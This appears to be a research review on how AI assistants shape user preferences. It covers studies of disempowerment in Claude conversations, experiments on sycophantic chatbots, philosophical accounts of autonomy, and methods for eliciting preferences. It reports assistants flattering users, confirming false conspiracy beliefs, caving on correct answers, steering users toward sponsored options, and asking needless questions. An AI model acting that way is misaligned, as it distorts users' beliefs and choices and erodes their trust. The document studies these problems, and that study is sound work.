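*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about real ratings on a much larger scale, using conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers looked for three risks. A conversation could lead a user to believe something false, for instance by confirming her suspicion that the neighbours are spying on her. She could leave a moral judgement to the assistant, such as whether her partner is a bad person. Or she could hand over an action that depends on her values, such as writing the message that ends a relationship. The researchers call this *disempowerment potential* because they can see the risk in a log but can seldom tell what the user really values.

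Claude models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind of severe case, the potential for false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle contained a moderate or severe case of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. Most ratings therefore come from conversations where such cases are rare.

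The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-ups in the flagged conversations with the share in all of them:

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-ups |
|---|---|
| moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions | above average for all three |
| signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | above average |
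| signs that the user had made a value judgement that wasn't really their own | well below average |
| signs that the user had acted against their own values | well below average |

In the December conversations, some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users who had adopted a conspiracy theory wrote things like "you've opened my eyes". Some had ended relationships or confronted people because of the theory, and most still believed it.

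The contrast is partly built into the method. The classifier treated regret as a sign that someone had acted against their values, so low ratings from these users are unsurprising. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative. Like Bob after his conversion to conspiracy theories, these users approve of what changed them and have no reason to complain as long as they hold those beliefs. Developers can therefore use low ratings to find harm that users have noticed, but they can't rule out unnoticed harm when ratings are high.

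Sharma and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this comparison. A rating applies to the whole conversation, so a user may have liked a different part of it. Nobody knows, also, how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. The pattern held across all subject areas, so it doesn't arise only because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

People who leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may also differ from those who don't. Flagged conversations became more common in the rated data during the year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to new models, users becoming more open about their troubles, or a change in who left ratings.

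They also tested whether a preference model would reward the same behaviour. Claude wrote 3,600 conversations in which a user invites disempowerment, for example by asking to be told what to do, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies, and the preference model, which was trained to value helpful, honest and harmless answers, picked the best from larger and larger samples of them. The share of disempowering replies among its picks stayed about the same as the samples grew, which suggests that the preference model neither favoured nor penalised them.

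So, unlike the raw ratings, this preference model didn't favour the behaviour, but it wouldn't correct it either. The test is weak evidence about ordinary use because the researchers chose prompts to provoke bad replies. The grader was also unreliable, and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical advice because one reply included a phrase like "but you know best".

### Experiments with agreeable assistants

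The Claude.ai data don't show what would have happened if users had talked to a different assistant. Experiments can show this, at least for groups, by giving comparable people different assistants. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict from their lives and discuss it with a chatbot, which endorsed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the other half had done.

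On seven-point scales, people whom the chatbot endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

Nobody can say who was at fault in those 800 conflicts, so feeling more in the right wasn't necessarily a mistake. But Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves as someone an online community had already judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. A bigger limitation is that the study had no neutral chatbot, so the higher ratings may show that people enjoy endorsement, or only that they dislike being criticized.

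Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. One version was an ordinary assistant with no special instructions. The other three were told to put accuracy before agreement, to be gently agreeable, or to agree almost regardless of the facts. In a separate test, where a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up with the right answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary version and 9 percent for the most agreeable one.

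Participants were least satisfied with the accurate version, rating it 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary one. They also found it less respectful and less trustworthy. Their ratings of the most agreeable version didn't differ significantly from their ratings of the ordinary one, although the agreeable version was far worse at sticking to a correct answer.

The participants never saw that accuracy test, so they didn't knowingly choose errors. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it. The agreeable versions did no obvious damage. People changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, and when another 198 people used the versions for feedback on emails, the finished emails were about equally good. In this study, satisfaction was very weak evidence of how much the assistant had helped.

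An experiment by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gives a more favourable picture of users. The 1,510 participants faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot. Sixty-two percent of the considerations raised by the chatbot's ordinary version supported the person's leaning.

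After this one-sided advice, people with opposite leanings moved closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and answers to questions with a correct solution became slightly more accurate. If people had taken the advice at face value, the two sides should have moved further apart, as 82 percent of 249 surveyed researchers expected. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments the chatbot mentions.

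They also tested a version instructed to be more flattering. It didn't bring the two sides significantly closer together than deciding alone did, so the additional flattery cancelled most of the benefit. Users rated this version 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. These differences were tiny, but in this comparison users at least gave the better adviser higher ratings.

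These experiments conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, and Naveed and Fain's participants gave their lowest ratings to the version most willing to disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with more flattery. People may rate an assistant lower for contradicting them but no higher for praising them more than they are used to. If so, training on ratings would mainly discourage disagreement. The stakes also differed, since most people care more about being in the right in their own quarrels than about a decision in an economics experiment.

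### Choosing to defer

Users who are satisfied when an assistant decides for them are not necessarily poor judges of what is good for them. Suppose Ana knows that she has no patience for comparing hotels, has found the assistant sensible before, and tells it to just pick one. If she then gives its choice a thumbs-up, she is approving of an arrangement that she chose. People make similar arrangements with doctors, accountants and well-travelled friends, and most of us see nothing wrong with that.

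Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone isn't a problem in itself, and they mention "a robust human desire to defer" as a possible explanation for their results. Their preference-model test can't separate that desire from harm. If a user asks for a moral verdict, the test counts a direct answer as disempowering, but not a refusal or a reply that sends her back to her own values. Someone who asks a direct question may reasonably prefer a direct answer. Some of the above-average approval on Claude.ai may likewise come from users rewarding Claude for doing what they asked.

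Distrusting ratings can also be paternalistic. When a developer overrules its users, its staff decide what a good conversation is. Overruling them may have been right for the GPT-4o update, but a company could use the same argument to dismiss any rating it didn't like. Naveed and Fain's participants were entitled to care about being treated with respect, even when an assistant's answers were accurate.

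However, we can doubt what a rating proves without overruling the person who gave it. Ana is the authority on whether she is pleased, but her pleasure can't establish whether the hotel is quiet, or whether she would have wanted a spa if the assistant hadn't suggested one. The simulated traveller who thanked the model for a nonexistent booking hadn't chosen to defer to the model on whether she had a ticket.

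Deferring also makes a rating less informative about the choice. If Ana lets the assistant pick the hotel, she relies on it to choose for her parents' benefit and may never look at the alternatives. She would probably be just as pleased with a hotel that had paid to be listed first. Her thumbs-up is therefore weak evidence that the assistant chose well, though it is good evidence that she likes not having to choose.

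Respecting users doesn't necessarily mean following their ratings. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they expect from AI. But their own participants preferred the versions that were less accurate under pressure. A developer who trains on ratings chooses, on users' behalf, to follow what they reward in the moment over what they say they want from an assistant.

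## Ownership and endorsement as marks of a genuine preference

A thumbs-up shows that Ana liked the plan, but she could still have doubts about the wish behind it. Her parents might love the pools while she wonders why she gave up on a quiet guesthouse. Or rain might spoil the weekend, and she might still think a spa was the right thing to want. One way to find out whether the spa was her own preference is to see whether she stands by it after the conversation.

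A person can stand by a preference in two senses. She *endorses* it if, on reflection, she approves of having it or of how she came to have it. She has *psychological ownership* of it if she feels that it is "mine", which needs no reflection. Philosophers have mostly discussed endorsement, in debates about *autonomy*, or governing oneself, while psychologists have measured ownership.

### Wanting to want a spa

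According to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of what makes a desire someone's own is the most influential. Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. An addict may crave a drug (a first-order desire) and wish that the craving didn't control him (a second-order desire). For Frankfurt, a desire is a person's own if she wants to have it, wants it to lead to action, and has no higher-level objection to wanting this. The unwilling addict's craving fails this test. Pomona College's notes on Frankfurt's 1971 paper add the *wanton*, who never takes a view on which of his desires should move him and whose will isn't free either.

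Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers took up his idea as a model of autonomy. In Gerald Dworkin's version, quoted in Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), autonomy is the capacity to reflect critically on first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin dropped an explicit requirement that people identify with their desires, partly in response to objections, and required only that they be able to ask themselves whether they do.

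Suppose the assistant's compliments about her good taste made Ana want the spa. If she is embarrassed that praise moves her so easily, and would rather this wish didn't decide the booking, then on Frankfurt's account the wish isn't her own, even though she said yes. The wish is her own if she likes being the sort of daughter who spoils her parents and is happy for that to decide the booking.

The budget is a harder case. Ana volunteered "under 600 euros", so it is the clearest reported preference on her list. But she may regard her thrift as a fault and wish it influenced her less where her parents are concerned, in which case the preference would fail Frankfurt's test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the general problem as a dilemma. If identifying with a desire only means admitting to having it, people can identify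 with an addiction. If it means approving of the desire, many authentic parts of a person don't qualify, because nobody approves of everything about herself.

Frankfurt's test also doesn't depend on how the desire arose. If Ana wholeheartedly approves of wanting the spa, it makes no difference whether the assistant hid the 280-euro guesthouse from her.

### Looking back at how the wish arose

John Christman tried to remedy this by bringing in the desire's history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions from Christman's first version, published in 1991. In simpler words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

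- she didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention
- her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection
- her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception

In a later work, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman asks whether a person would feel deeply alienated from a desire if she reflected on how it came about. To be alienated is to want to reject the desire and resist its effects, as if it were an external force. His example is a revolutionary who discovers that her devotion to the cause is due entirely to kidnapping and torture she had forgotten. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, it isn't autonomous. The test is her attitude to the desire given its history, not her attitude to the history alone. For example, someone can think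 his upbringing was too strict and still accept the person he became.

Suppose Ana learns that the assistant listed the spa first because the hotel had paid. She may lose interest in the spa, which suggests that her preference depended on not knowing about the payment. Or she may be annoyed with the assistant and still want the warm pools for her father's back. In that case, the assistant has wronged her, but the preference is hers. Whether the assistant manipulated her depends on how it influenced her, and that doesn't settle whether she would keep the preference once she knew.

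Salvi and colleagues nearly ran this test when they told readers of e-books which books had sponsors. Most who had wanted their book still wanted it, but they had learned only part of the history, because nobody told them that the chatbot had talked down the other books.

People remember badly how their preferences formed. Participants in a study by Zindulka and colleagues, for example, claimed a chatbot's ideas as their own. If Ana wrongly believes the spa was her idea, she can sincerely approve of a history that never happened. Christman's test therefore needs a record of where her preference came from as well as her honest opinion.

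Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, objects that the test is too weak. If only deep alienation counts against a desire, almost any desire passes unless it involves a serious inner conflict. If milder discomfort also counts, the test becomes as demanding as the one Christman wanted to replace. Quante would instead start from the presumption that people are autonomous and let particular challenges overturn it. Ana's preference for the spa would then count as her own unless something specific, such as the payment, gave a reason for doubt.

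The objection is especially serious for everyday requests. Christman's 2009 conditions, which Quante reproduces, concern people's "basic organizing values and commitments", and few people have ever felt alienated from a preference for a type of hotel. If Ana wouldn't mind learning that she took the first option, she passes the non-alienation test, although she never cared about the spa. The test can therefore rule out some preferences that an assistant planted, but it can't distinguish a real wish from indifference.

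### Wants that shrink to fit

In a well-known fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster uses the fox in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter from a book first published in 1983, to question a basic assumption of utilitarian theory, that a good social choice is one that satisfies people's wants. The fox's preference can't justify withholding the grapes, even though he no longer wants them, because he stopped wanting them when he came to believe he couldn't have them. Elster calls a preference that forms in this way an *adaptive preference*.

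People who shop through an assistant judge what is available by what it shows them. Suppose Ana wants a quiet guesthouse without stairs, and the assistant wrongly tells her there are none. She decides that guesthouses are stuffy anyway, picks a spa instead and gives the plan the highest rating. A week later she still approves of her choice. Her present attitudes don't show that she lost anything, because the mistaken search led her to stop wanting a guesthouse.

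Adjusting to what is possible can also be sensible. If Ana knows that every guesthouse is full and decides to look for things her parents would enjoy at a spa, she is doing what Elster calls *character planning*. He thinks this is good for autonomy, or at least not bad in the same way. Colburn points out that Elster has trouble explaining the difference. The difference can't be that the fox's change is unconscious, because most desires for food and sleep also arise unconsciously. Nor can it be that higher-order preferences guide character planning, because those preferences may be adaptive too.

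Colburn himself proposes that the fox's preference has a *covert* explanation, one that holds only as long as the fox doesn't know about it. The fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour while believing that he thinks so just because they are out of reach. In an example Colburn borrows from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames advertising ice cream during a film. A viewer who learns about this may find reasons of her own for wanting ice cream, or she may come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the hidden frames no longer explain a sincere preference.

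Colburn's test is narrower than the idea of hidden influence in Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation. Ana's "four stars" requirement would fail the test only if it depended on her ignorance, not merely if she happened not to know something. The requirement may exist only because she didn't read the line, in which case it isn't her preference at all. Her dislike of guesthouses is a preference, but it probably fails the test, because she would probably drop it if she learned that it began with a failed search.

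### When influence shapes the approval too

All three accounts face a difficulty that philosophers have discussed since the 1980s. Whatever gave Ana the preference may also have given her the standards by which she approves of it. Set out in steps, the objection is:

1. A preference is a person's own only if she endorses it on reflection.
2. An influence that shapes her preference can also shape the standards she reflects with.
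3. An endorsement that such an influence has produced is no more her own than the preference is.
4. So an endorsement can vouch for a preference only if the endorsement is her own too.
5. By the first premise, this requires a further endorsement, which the same influence can also shape.
6. So either the endorsements never end, or they end with one that nothing vouches for.

For instance, the assistant tells Ana that devoted daughters pamper their parents, and she comes to want the spa. When she asks herself whether she approves of wanting it, she finds that she does, but the claim that produced her desire also produced her approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes a more extreme case, in which a hypnotist implants a desire together with every attitude that Frankfurt's test requires.

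A person's judgement of a desire can even be less authentic than the desire itself. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she disapproves of her reluctance. By Frankfurt's test, the reluctance isn't truly hers because she disapproves of it, yet it looks more like her own than the disapproval does.

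The second premise is true, but how much it matters depends on the influence. A ten-minute chat about hotels is unlikely to change what Ana thinks about money, honesty or her parents' comfort, so she can use those standards to judge the spa. An assistant that has advised her every day for years has had more opportunity to change those standards. The third premise is too broad if it covers all influence, because Ana's parents taught her many of the standards she uses. It must distinguish influences that damage her judgement from those that improve it. Dworkin made the same point and admitted that he had no general account of the difference.

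*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two kinds of reply. One, given by Frankfurt and Michael Bratman, looks to the structure of a person's attitudes. For Frankfurt, the regress can stop when a person is satisfied with her desire and has no further objection to it. But this doesn't help with the hypnotist, whose victim is also satisfied.

Dworkin, Christman and Mele instead set conditions on how a person reflects. Christman requires that no distorting factor guarantee the result, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that leaves almost no room for questions. This avoids the regress because the absence of intimidation is a fact about the person's situation, which she doesn't need to endorse. The drawback is that we need a list of distorting factors. For an assistant, that means deciding which of its methods are manipulative, so endorsement relies on an account of manipulation and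 can't replace one.

Even with such a list, some influence may go too deep for the test to detect. Paul Benson describes a successful student who feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so thoroughly that she probably wouldn't have resisted them had she watched it happen. Andrea Westlund offers a different test, asking whether a person is answerable to others for her commitments. Ana might pass if her brother objected that their mother hates saunas and she took the point seriously. Having reasons ready wouldn't be enough, since Wu's annotators easily defended answers they had rejected.

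For an assistant, the conditions on reflection are the most useful of these replies because they can partly be checked. A developer can find out whether Ana saw the guesthouse and knew about the payment, even if nobody can tell whether her deepest values are authentic. Her approval is better evidence if she gives it with this information and away from the assistant that influenced her, though it could still be mistaken.

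People can also reflect on what they want and still get it wrong, even without outside influence. Christman cites Thomas Hardy's character Jude, who is in love with his cousin Sue but tells himself that he feels only friendly concern. His jealousy and cold sweats are better evidence of what he wants than his considered opinion. This is a reason to look at what people later do as well as what they approve of.

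### Goals from GPT-5.2

Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, measured how much people felt their goals were their own and how they later behaved. In early 2026, they recruited 470 US adults who had not already made New Year's resolutions. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including where their time had gone and what had felt rewarding or frustrating. A randomly chosen half then wrote three personal goals. The others had to retype, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had written based on their reflections.

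Both groups' goals were supposed to be *SMART* (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound). A language model scored how well each goal met these criteria, and human raters agreed closely with its scores on a sample of 90. Two weeks later, 332 participants returned and reported whether they had done anything towards each goal.

| | Wrote their own goals | Received GPT-5.2's goals |
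|---|---|---|
| formal quality (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| psychological ownership (1 to 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| commitment (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| "reflects what I truly want" (1 to 7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| confidence in achieving the goal (1 to 7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| acted on at least two goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The model's goals scored much better on the checklist, yet people felt less attached to them and did less about them. People were also less confident about these goals, although Chi and colleagues had expected the added clarity to make them at least as confident. They remembered the model's goals less accurately too, though these contained more numbers and deadlines to remember. Their sense of ownership did not grow with time, averaging 4.23 after two weeks.

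On average, participants still rated the model's goals above the middle of the scale for "reflects what I truly want" and close to the middle for ownership. Many seem to have found that a goal suited them fairly well without feeling that it was theirs.

### What ownership explains

Chi and colleagues then asked whether the loss of ownership could explain the other differences. A *mediation analysis* divides the gap between two groups into a part that runs through an intermediate variable and a remainder:

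total gap = *a* · *b* + *c*′

Here *a* is the difference in ownership between the groups, *b* is the difference in commitment associated with one point of ownership among people in the same group, and *c*′ is the part of the commitment gap that ownership doesn't explain. The groups differed by 2.03 points in ownership and 1.52 in commitment. For people with average self-efficacy (a general belief in one's own abilities), the researchers estimated that ownership accounted for 1.29 points of the commitment gap, or about 85 percent. Ownership also accounted for the whole gap in confidence and in "what I truly want", while formal quality explained none of these differences.

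The result for behaviour was weaker. Ownership accounted for 32 percent of the effect on whether people acted, and the margin of error reached almost to zero. The other two thirds must have had other causes. Perhaps people forgot goals they hadn't worded themselves, or those who wrote their own chose things they were already planning to do.

The researchers randomly assigned who wrote the goals, but they only measured ownership. They stress that people rated ownership before they could act, so acting can't have caused the feeling, but a third factor could have caused both. Someone who dislikes running and receives a goal of running a five-kilometre race will probably feel little ownership and do little running, because the goal is wrong for her.

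GPT-5.2's goals may have fit the participants poorly, since it knew nothing about them beyond a short text about the previous year. People writing their own goals could draw on everything they knew about their lives. The two sets of goals therefore differed in content as well as authorship, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of each. To separate them, researchers could have some people write their own goals and give others goals with the same content from a model.

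The drop in commitment explained by lower ownership was about 55 percent larger for people one standard deviation below average in self-efficacy (1.57 points) than for those one standard deviation above (1.01 points). Chi and colleagues warn that people who doubt themselves are also the most likely to ask an AI for help, but they base this on older research and didn't measure who seeks help. Self-efficacy raised the share of variation in ownership that their model explained by only 1.5 percentage points, so it is a poor guide to how any particular user will react.

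### When users have a say

Participants in this experiment couldn't refuse a goal, change it or ask for another. They had agreed to the study but not to the goals, so the goals weren't accepted suggestions like Ana's spa. The results show what happens when a model assigns people goals, and a user who chose from ten proposals might feel quite differently. Chi and colleagues argue that retyping, if anything, narrowed the gap, because it gave people some work to do on the text. But having to copy someone else's words exactly could also have emphasised that the goals weren't theirs.

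Research on writing suggests that people feel more ownership of AI-generated text when they have more influence over it. Chi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Draxler and colleagues that found this effect. The loss of ownership in that study was about 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 1.38 for the goals. They also cite Joshi and Vogel (2025), who found that people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the resulting text, and Kadoma and colleagues (2024), who found that a sense of control reduced the loss of ownership in workplace messages.

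More involvement doesn't necessarily lead to more action. In a 2026 study by Schimpf and colleagues, which Chi and colleagues describe as the closest to their own, a chatbot guided people through formulating their goals. The goals improved, but people were no more committed to them or inclined to act. In a second study by Schimpf and colleagues, people who used an AI coach for career goals made more progress over two weeks than people with no support, but not more than people who used a written questionnaire. The coach's distinctive effect was to make people feel accountable to someone, which can get them to act on a goal whether or not it feels like theirs.

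An edit button may not be enough to preserve ownership either, since the British adults who could edit AI-written paragraphs about their political opinions mostly left them unchanged. Chi and colleagues recommend that the user write the first draft and the model suggest improvements. This should preserve more ownership, though they didn't test it.

### When the signs disagree

Feeling that a preference is one's own, acting on it and approving of it on reflection often go together, but any of them can be missing:

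| Example | Feels like their own | They act on it | They approve, knowing how it arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's father does the back exercises his physiotherapist chose | no | yes | yes |
| Ana means to ring her parents every Sunday and keeps forgetting | yes | no | yes |
| Ana sends a harsh message an assistant wrote for her, and regrets it | no | yes | no |
| Ana books a spa she thinks was her idea, then learns about the paid placement and goes off it | yes | yes | no |

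The father's exercises feel foreign to him although nobody has manipulated him. Many goals in the experiment also felt foreign without manipulation, since the participants knew that a model had written them. The most effective manipulation may not feel foreign at all, as with the writers who adopted an assistant's opinions while finishing their own sentences. Low ownership is therefore a poor sign of manipulation. It is more useful as a warning that the user may not follow through, which matters when she has to do the work herself.

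A user's later actions are harder to fake than a rating, particularly when they take effort. They can still come from habit, pressure or a sense of accountability, and some users of Claude regretted messages they had sent. Actions are also weaker evidence of the user's preference when an assistant carries them out. Ana has to go running herself to meet a fitness goal, but the assistant can book the spa after she says yes once.

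In Ana's case, her reflective approval is the most informative of the three, provided she knows what the assistant left out and why it suggested the spa. If she knows this and still wants the spa because it would help her father's back, it no longer matters much who thought of it first. If she says only that it sounds fine, she may be endorsing the spa, or she may never have minded where her parents went.

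## Methods for telling the two apart

Once an assistant has shown Ana a spa hotel, it can no longer hear what she would ask for without having seen one. A week later, she may not remember which of them mentioned spa hotels first. The assistant therefore has to collect some of the evidence during the conversation. Other evidence has to come from many users or be collected over several weeks.

### Asking before offering

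The assistant starts by asking Ana an open, neutral question, such as what would make the weekend a good one for her parents. It records her answer before mentioning any hotel, theme or price. Whatever Ana names at this point is a reported preference. The wording needs care, because "How would you like to spoil them?" is open but already hints at a spa.

Research on writing supports this order. In *Timing Matters* (2025), people who came up with ideas alone before using a language model felt more autonomy and ownership than people who used the model from the start. Those who started with the model also ended up with ideas more like the model's. *Reactive Writers* suggests this happens because people stop searching their own memory when suggestions appear as they type, and start judging the suggestions instead.

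Users also seem to prefer general questions first and specific comparisons later. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, showed 328 people conversations with a recommendation system and had them pick its next reply. While the wishes in the conversation were still vague, most people picked questions about general features, such as what kind of film the user enjoys. Once the wishes were more definite, they preferred comparisons of particular items. This result doesn't show which questions get accurate answers.

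Open questions miss many preferences. In the invented pool example, 70 percent of the people who wanted a pool didn't mention one. People also describe their wishes badly. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), as few as two of a person's choices predicted their other choices as well as a prompt they had written did. Participants often trusted the less accurate method. An assistant that only asks open questions will therefore serve many users poorly, so it also needs to offer options afterwards. If Ana first says "quiet" and later picks a spa, the assistant should keep both answers.

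### Balanced options

When the assistant offers options, it can describe each one at the same length, include prices and drawbacks, and list them in random order. It can also add two answers, "none of these" and "no preference". If Ana picks "none of these", the assistant has missed something and should ask more. If she has no preference, it can leave the theme out of the specification and book whichever hotel best meets her other requirements.

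Equal descriptions matter because the chatbots that Salvi and colleagues tested promoted sponsored books partly by describing the other books blandly. Offering alternatives also guards against acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever is suggested, and allowing a "no preference" answer guards against made-up opinions.

But users may rarely pick "none of these", just as few of Pew's voters gave an answer that wasn't on the list they were shown. Even-handed descriptions also can't make up for a missing option, such as the 280-euro guesthouse. It isn't always clear what counts as balanced. If the spa has four drawbacks and the wine hotel has one, mentioning one drawback for each makes the spa look better than it is.

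### Assistants that question and assistants that suggest

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, compared assistants that ask with assistants that suggest. They had 486 people in the UK think of new uses for car parts such as cameras and speakers. One group worked alone and another chatted freely with GPT-4.1. The other three groups each started with an idea of their own, then worked with one of these versions of the model:

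- The question-led version described some alternative ideas by analogy, let the person choose one, and then asked questions to help develop it.
- The suggestion-led version proposed three alternatives and then three ways to elaborate, and the person did the rewriting.
- The model-led version rewrote the person's idea, which could be at most ten words long, and the person could then edit the result.

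Four experts from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the ideas without help from a model. Participants rated how much the idea was their own and how hard they had worked.

| Version | Idea quality | Ownership (1 to 7) | Mental workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| question-led | 2.96 | 5.71 | 60 |
| suggestion-led | 2.78 | 5.24 | 58 |
| model-led | 3.11 | 5.03 | 41 |
| ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 4.99 | 50 |
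| no model | 2.68 | 6.11 | 57 |

Only the question-led and model-led versions produced significantly better ideas than working alone. Ownership was significantly higher with questions than with rewriting, but not with suggestions. The researchers also read 20 conversations from each group that had used a model. In the model-led sample, 90 percent of people simply accepted the rewrite. In the suggestion-led sample, a quarter added nothing and 55 percent added only minor details, often ones the model had already proposed. Everyone in the question-led sample developed their idea substantially.

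People's ideas also moved further from the group's average after the questions, and closer to it after suggestions or rewriting. In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for students. Questions again led to better ideas than working alone and a stronger sense of ownership than rewriting. But this time the suggestion-led version did well on variety, so suggestions don't always make ideas more alike.

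The most useful result for elicitation is the 90 percent who accepted the rewrite. Their acceptance isn't much evidence of which parts they wanted. But participants were inventing things, so they had no earlier wishes for a model to override. The question-led version also offered ideas before asking anything, so the experiment didn't test purely open questions. The memory experiment showed that a stronger sense of ownership doesn't prove that an idea came from the user.

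### Labelling each requirement when it is made

CoTrace reconstructs the origin of a requirement from the log afterwards. An assistant could instead write it down at the time, while it still has the whole conversation. For Ana's spa, the label might contain:

- requirement: spa hotel
- origin: accepted suggestion
- offered together with: wine region, museum town (spa listed first)
- Ana's words: "the spa hotel, please"
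- applies to: her parents, this weekend

Most systems leave out the list of what the assistant offered, but that list shows that Ana mentioned a "family-run" hotel after a draft had used those words. A label like this adds no work for the user, since she doesn't have to read it.

*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) describes an "assumption ledger" that separates what a person has committed to from what the model has inferred. Users could endorse or dispute each entry, and the system would have to ask them before resolving a contradiction. The ledger is an untested design. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) argues that an interface should separate what a system has observed about a user from what it has concluded, and its prototype shows people the messages each conclusion is based on.

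Tagging a value as assumed is only useful if the tag changes what happens next. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), an agent worked from written briefs for an engineering calculation about where a part needs material, and tagged the values it had assumed. Under one policy, it asked 45 questions about briefs that already contained everything it needed. Limiting it to questions about its tagged assumptions eliminated these, but also lost three correct results because the agent didn't ask about items it had tagged. The paper raises the possibility of forcing the agent to settle every assumption that affects the design before it finishes, but doesn't test this, and it could lead to many unnecessary questions.

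### Reading the specification back

Before searching, the assistant can show Ana the list with its own contributions marked. It might write that she asked for somewhere quiet under 600 euros, that it suggested the spa, and that it assumed four stars. She can then keep each item, drop it or mark it as nice to have. This should be most useful for catching silent additions, because Ana may never have seen them.

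The list should look unfinished, because Ana may question a plain list more readily than an itinerary with photographs. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked ten people about interfaces that a model had generated for tasks such as planning an event. The participants came up with 332 changes when the researchers prompted them to consider some, but several said a polished design hadn't looked like something they could change, and one had trouble imagining an alternative after seeing one.

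Marking the assumptions isn't enough to make people check them well. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. People did badly with its ordinary display, which listed every step. For example, ten of twelve attempts to work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer. The researchers built another display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were hardly more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A read-back of Ana's list could likewise make her feel that she has checked it, even if she has missed an error.

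Giving the user something to do may work better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. Some first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both exercises, and some did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most and didn't increase mental load, but participants thought the exercise about changing a step was more helpful. So an assistant might ask Ana which line on the list she would drop first, instead of asking whether the list looks right.

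An inaccurate read-back can do harm by changing what the user wants. Wu found that annotators rarely objected when a page attributed the wrong choice to them. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, unknowingly defending a face they had rejected influenced people's later choices, and false records of people's political attitudes shifted their voting intentions. If the assistant wrongly reads back "you wanted a spa", Ana may come to want one partly because the assistant said she did.

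### Editing what a system has inferred

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested whether people can correct a system's conclusions about them. In one experiment, 450 people judged moral dilemmas, and in another, 449 people chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. One group only made choices. After each choice, the other two groups also saw three statements about what the system had inferred from it, such as how much they liked emotional depth in a film. One of these groups could only confirm or remove each statement, while the other could adjust it on a five-step scale, from wanting to skip such films to loving them.

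The researchers then checked how well the edited profile predicted choices that the system hadn't learned from, compared with a profile based on the same person's choices alone:

| Type of editing | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| confirm or remove | +4.5 points | no gain |
| move along the scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

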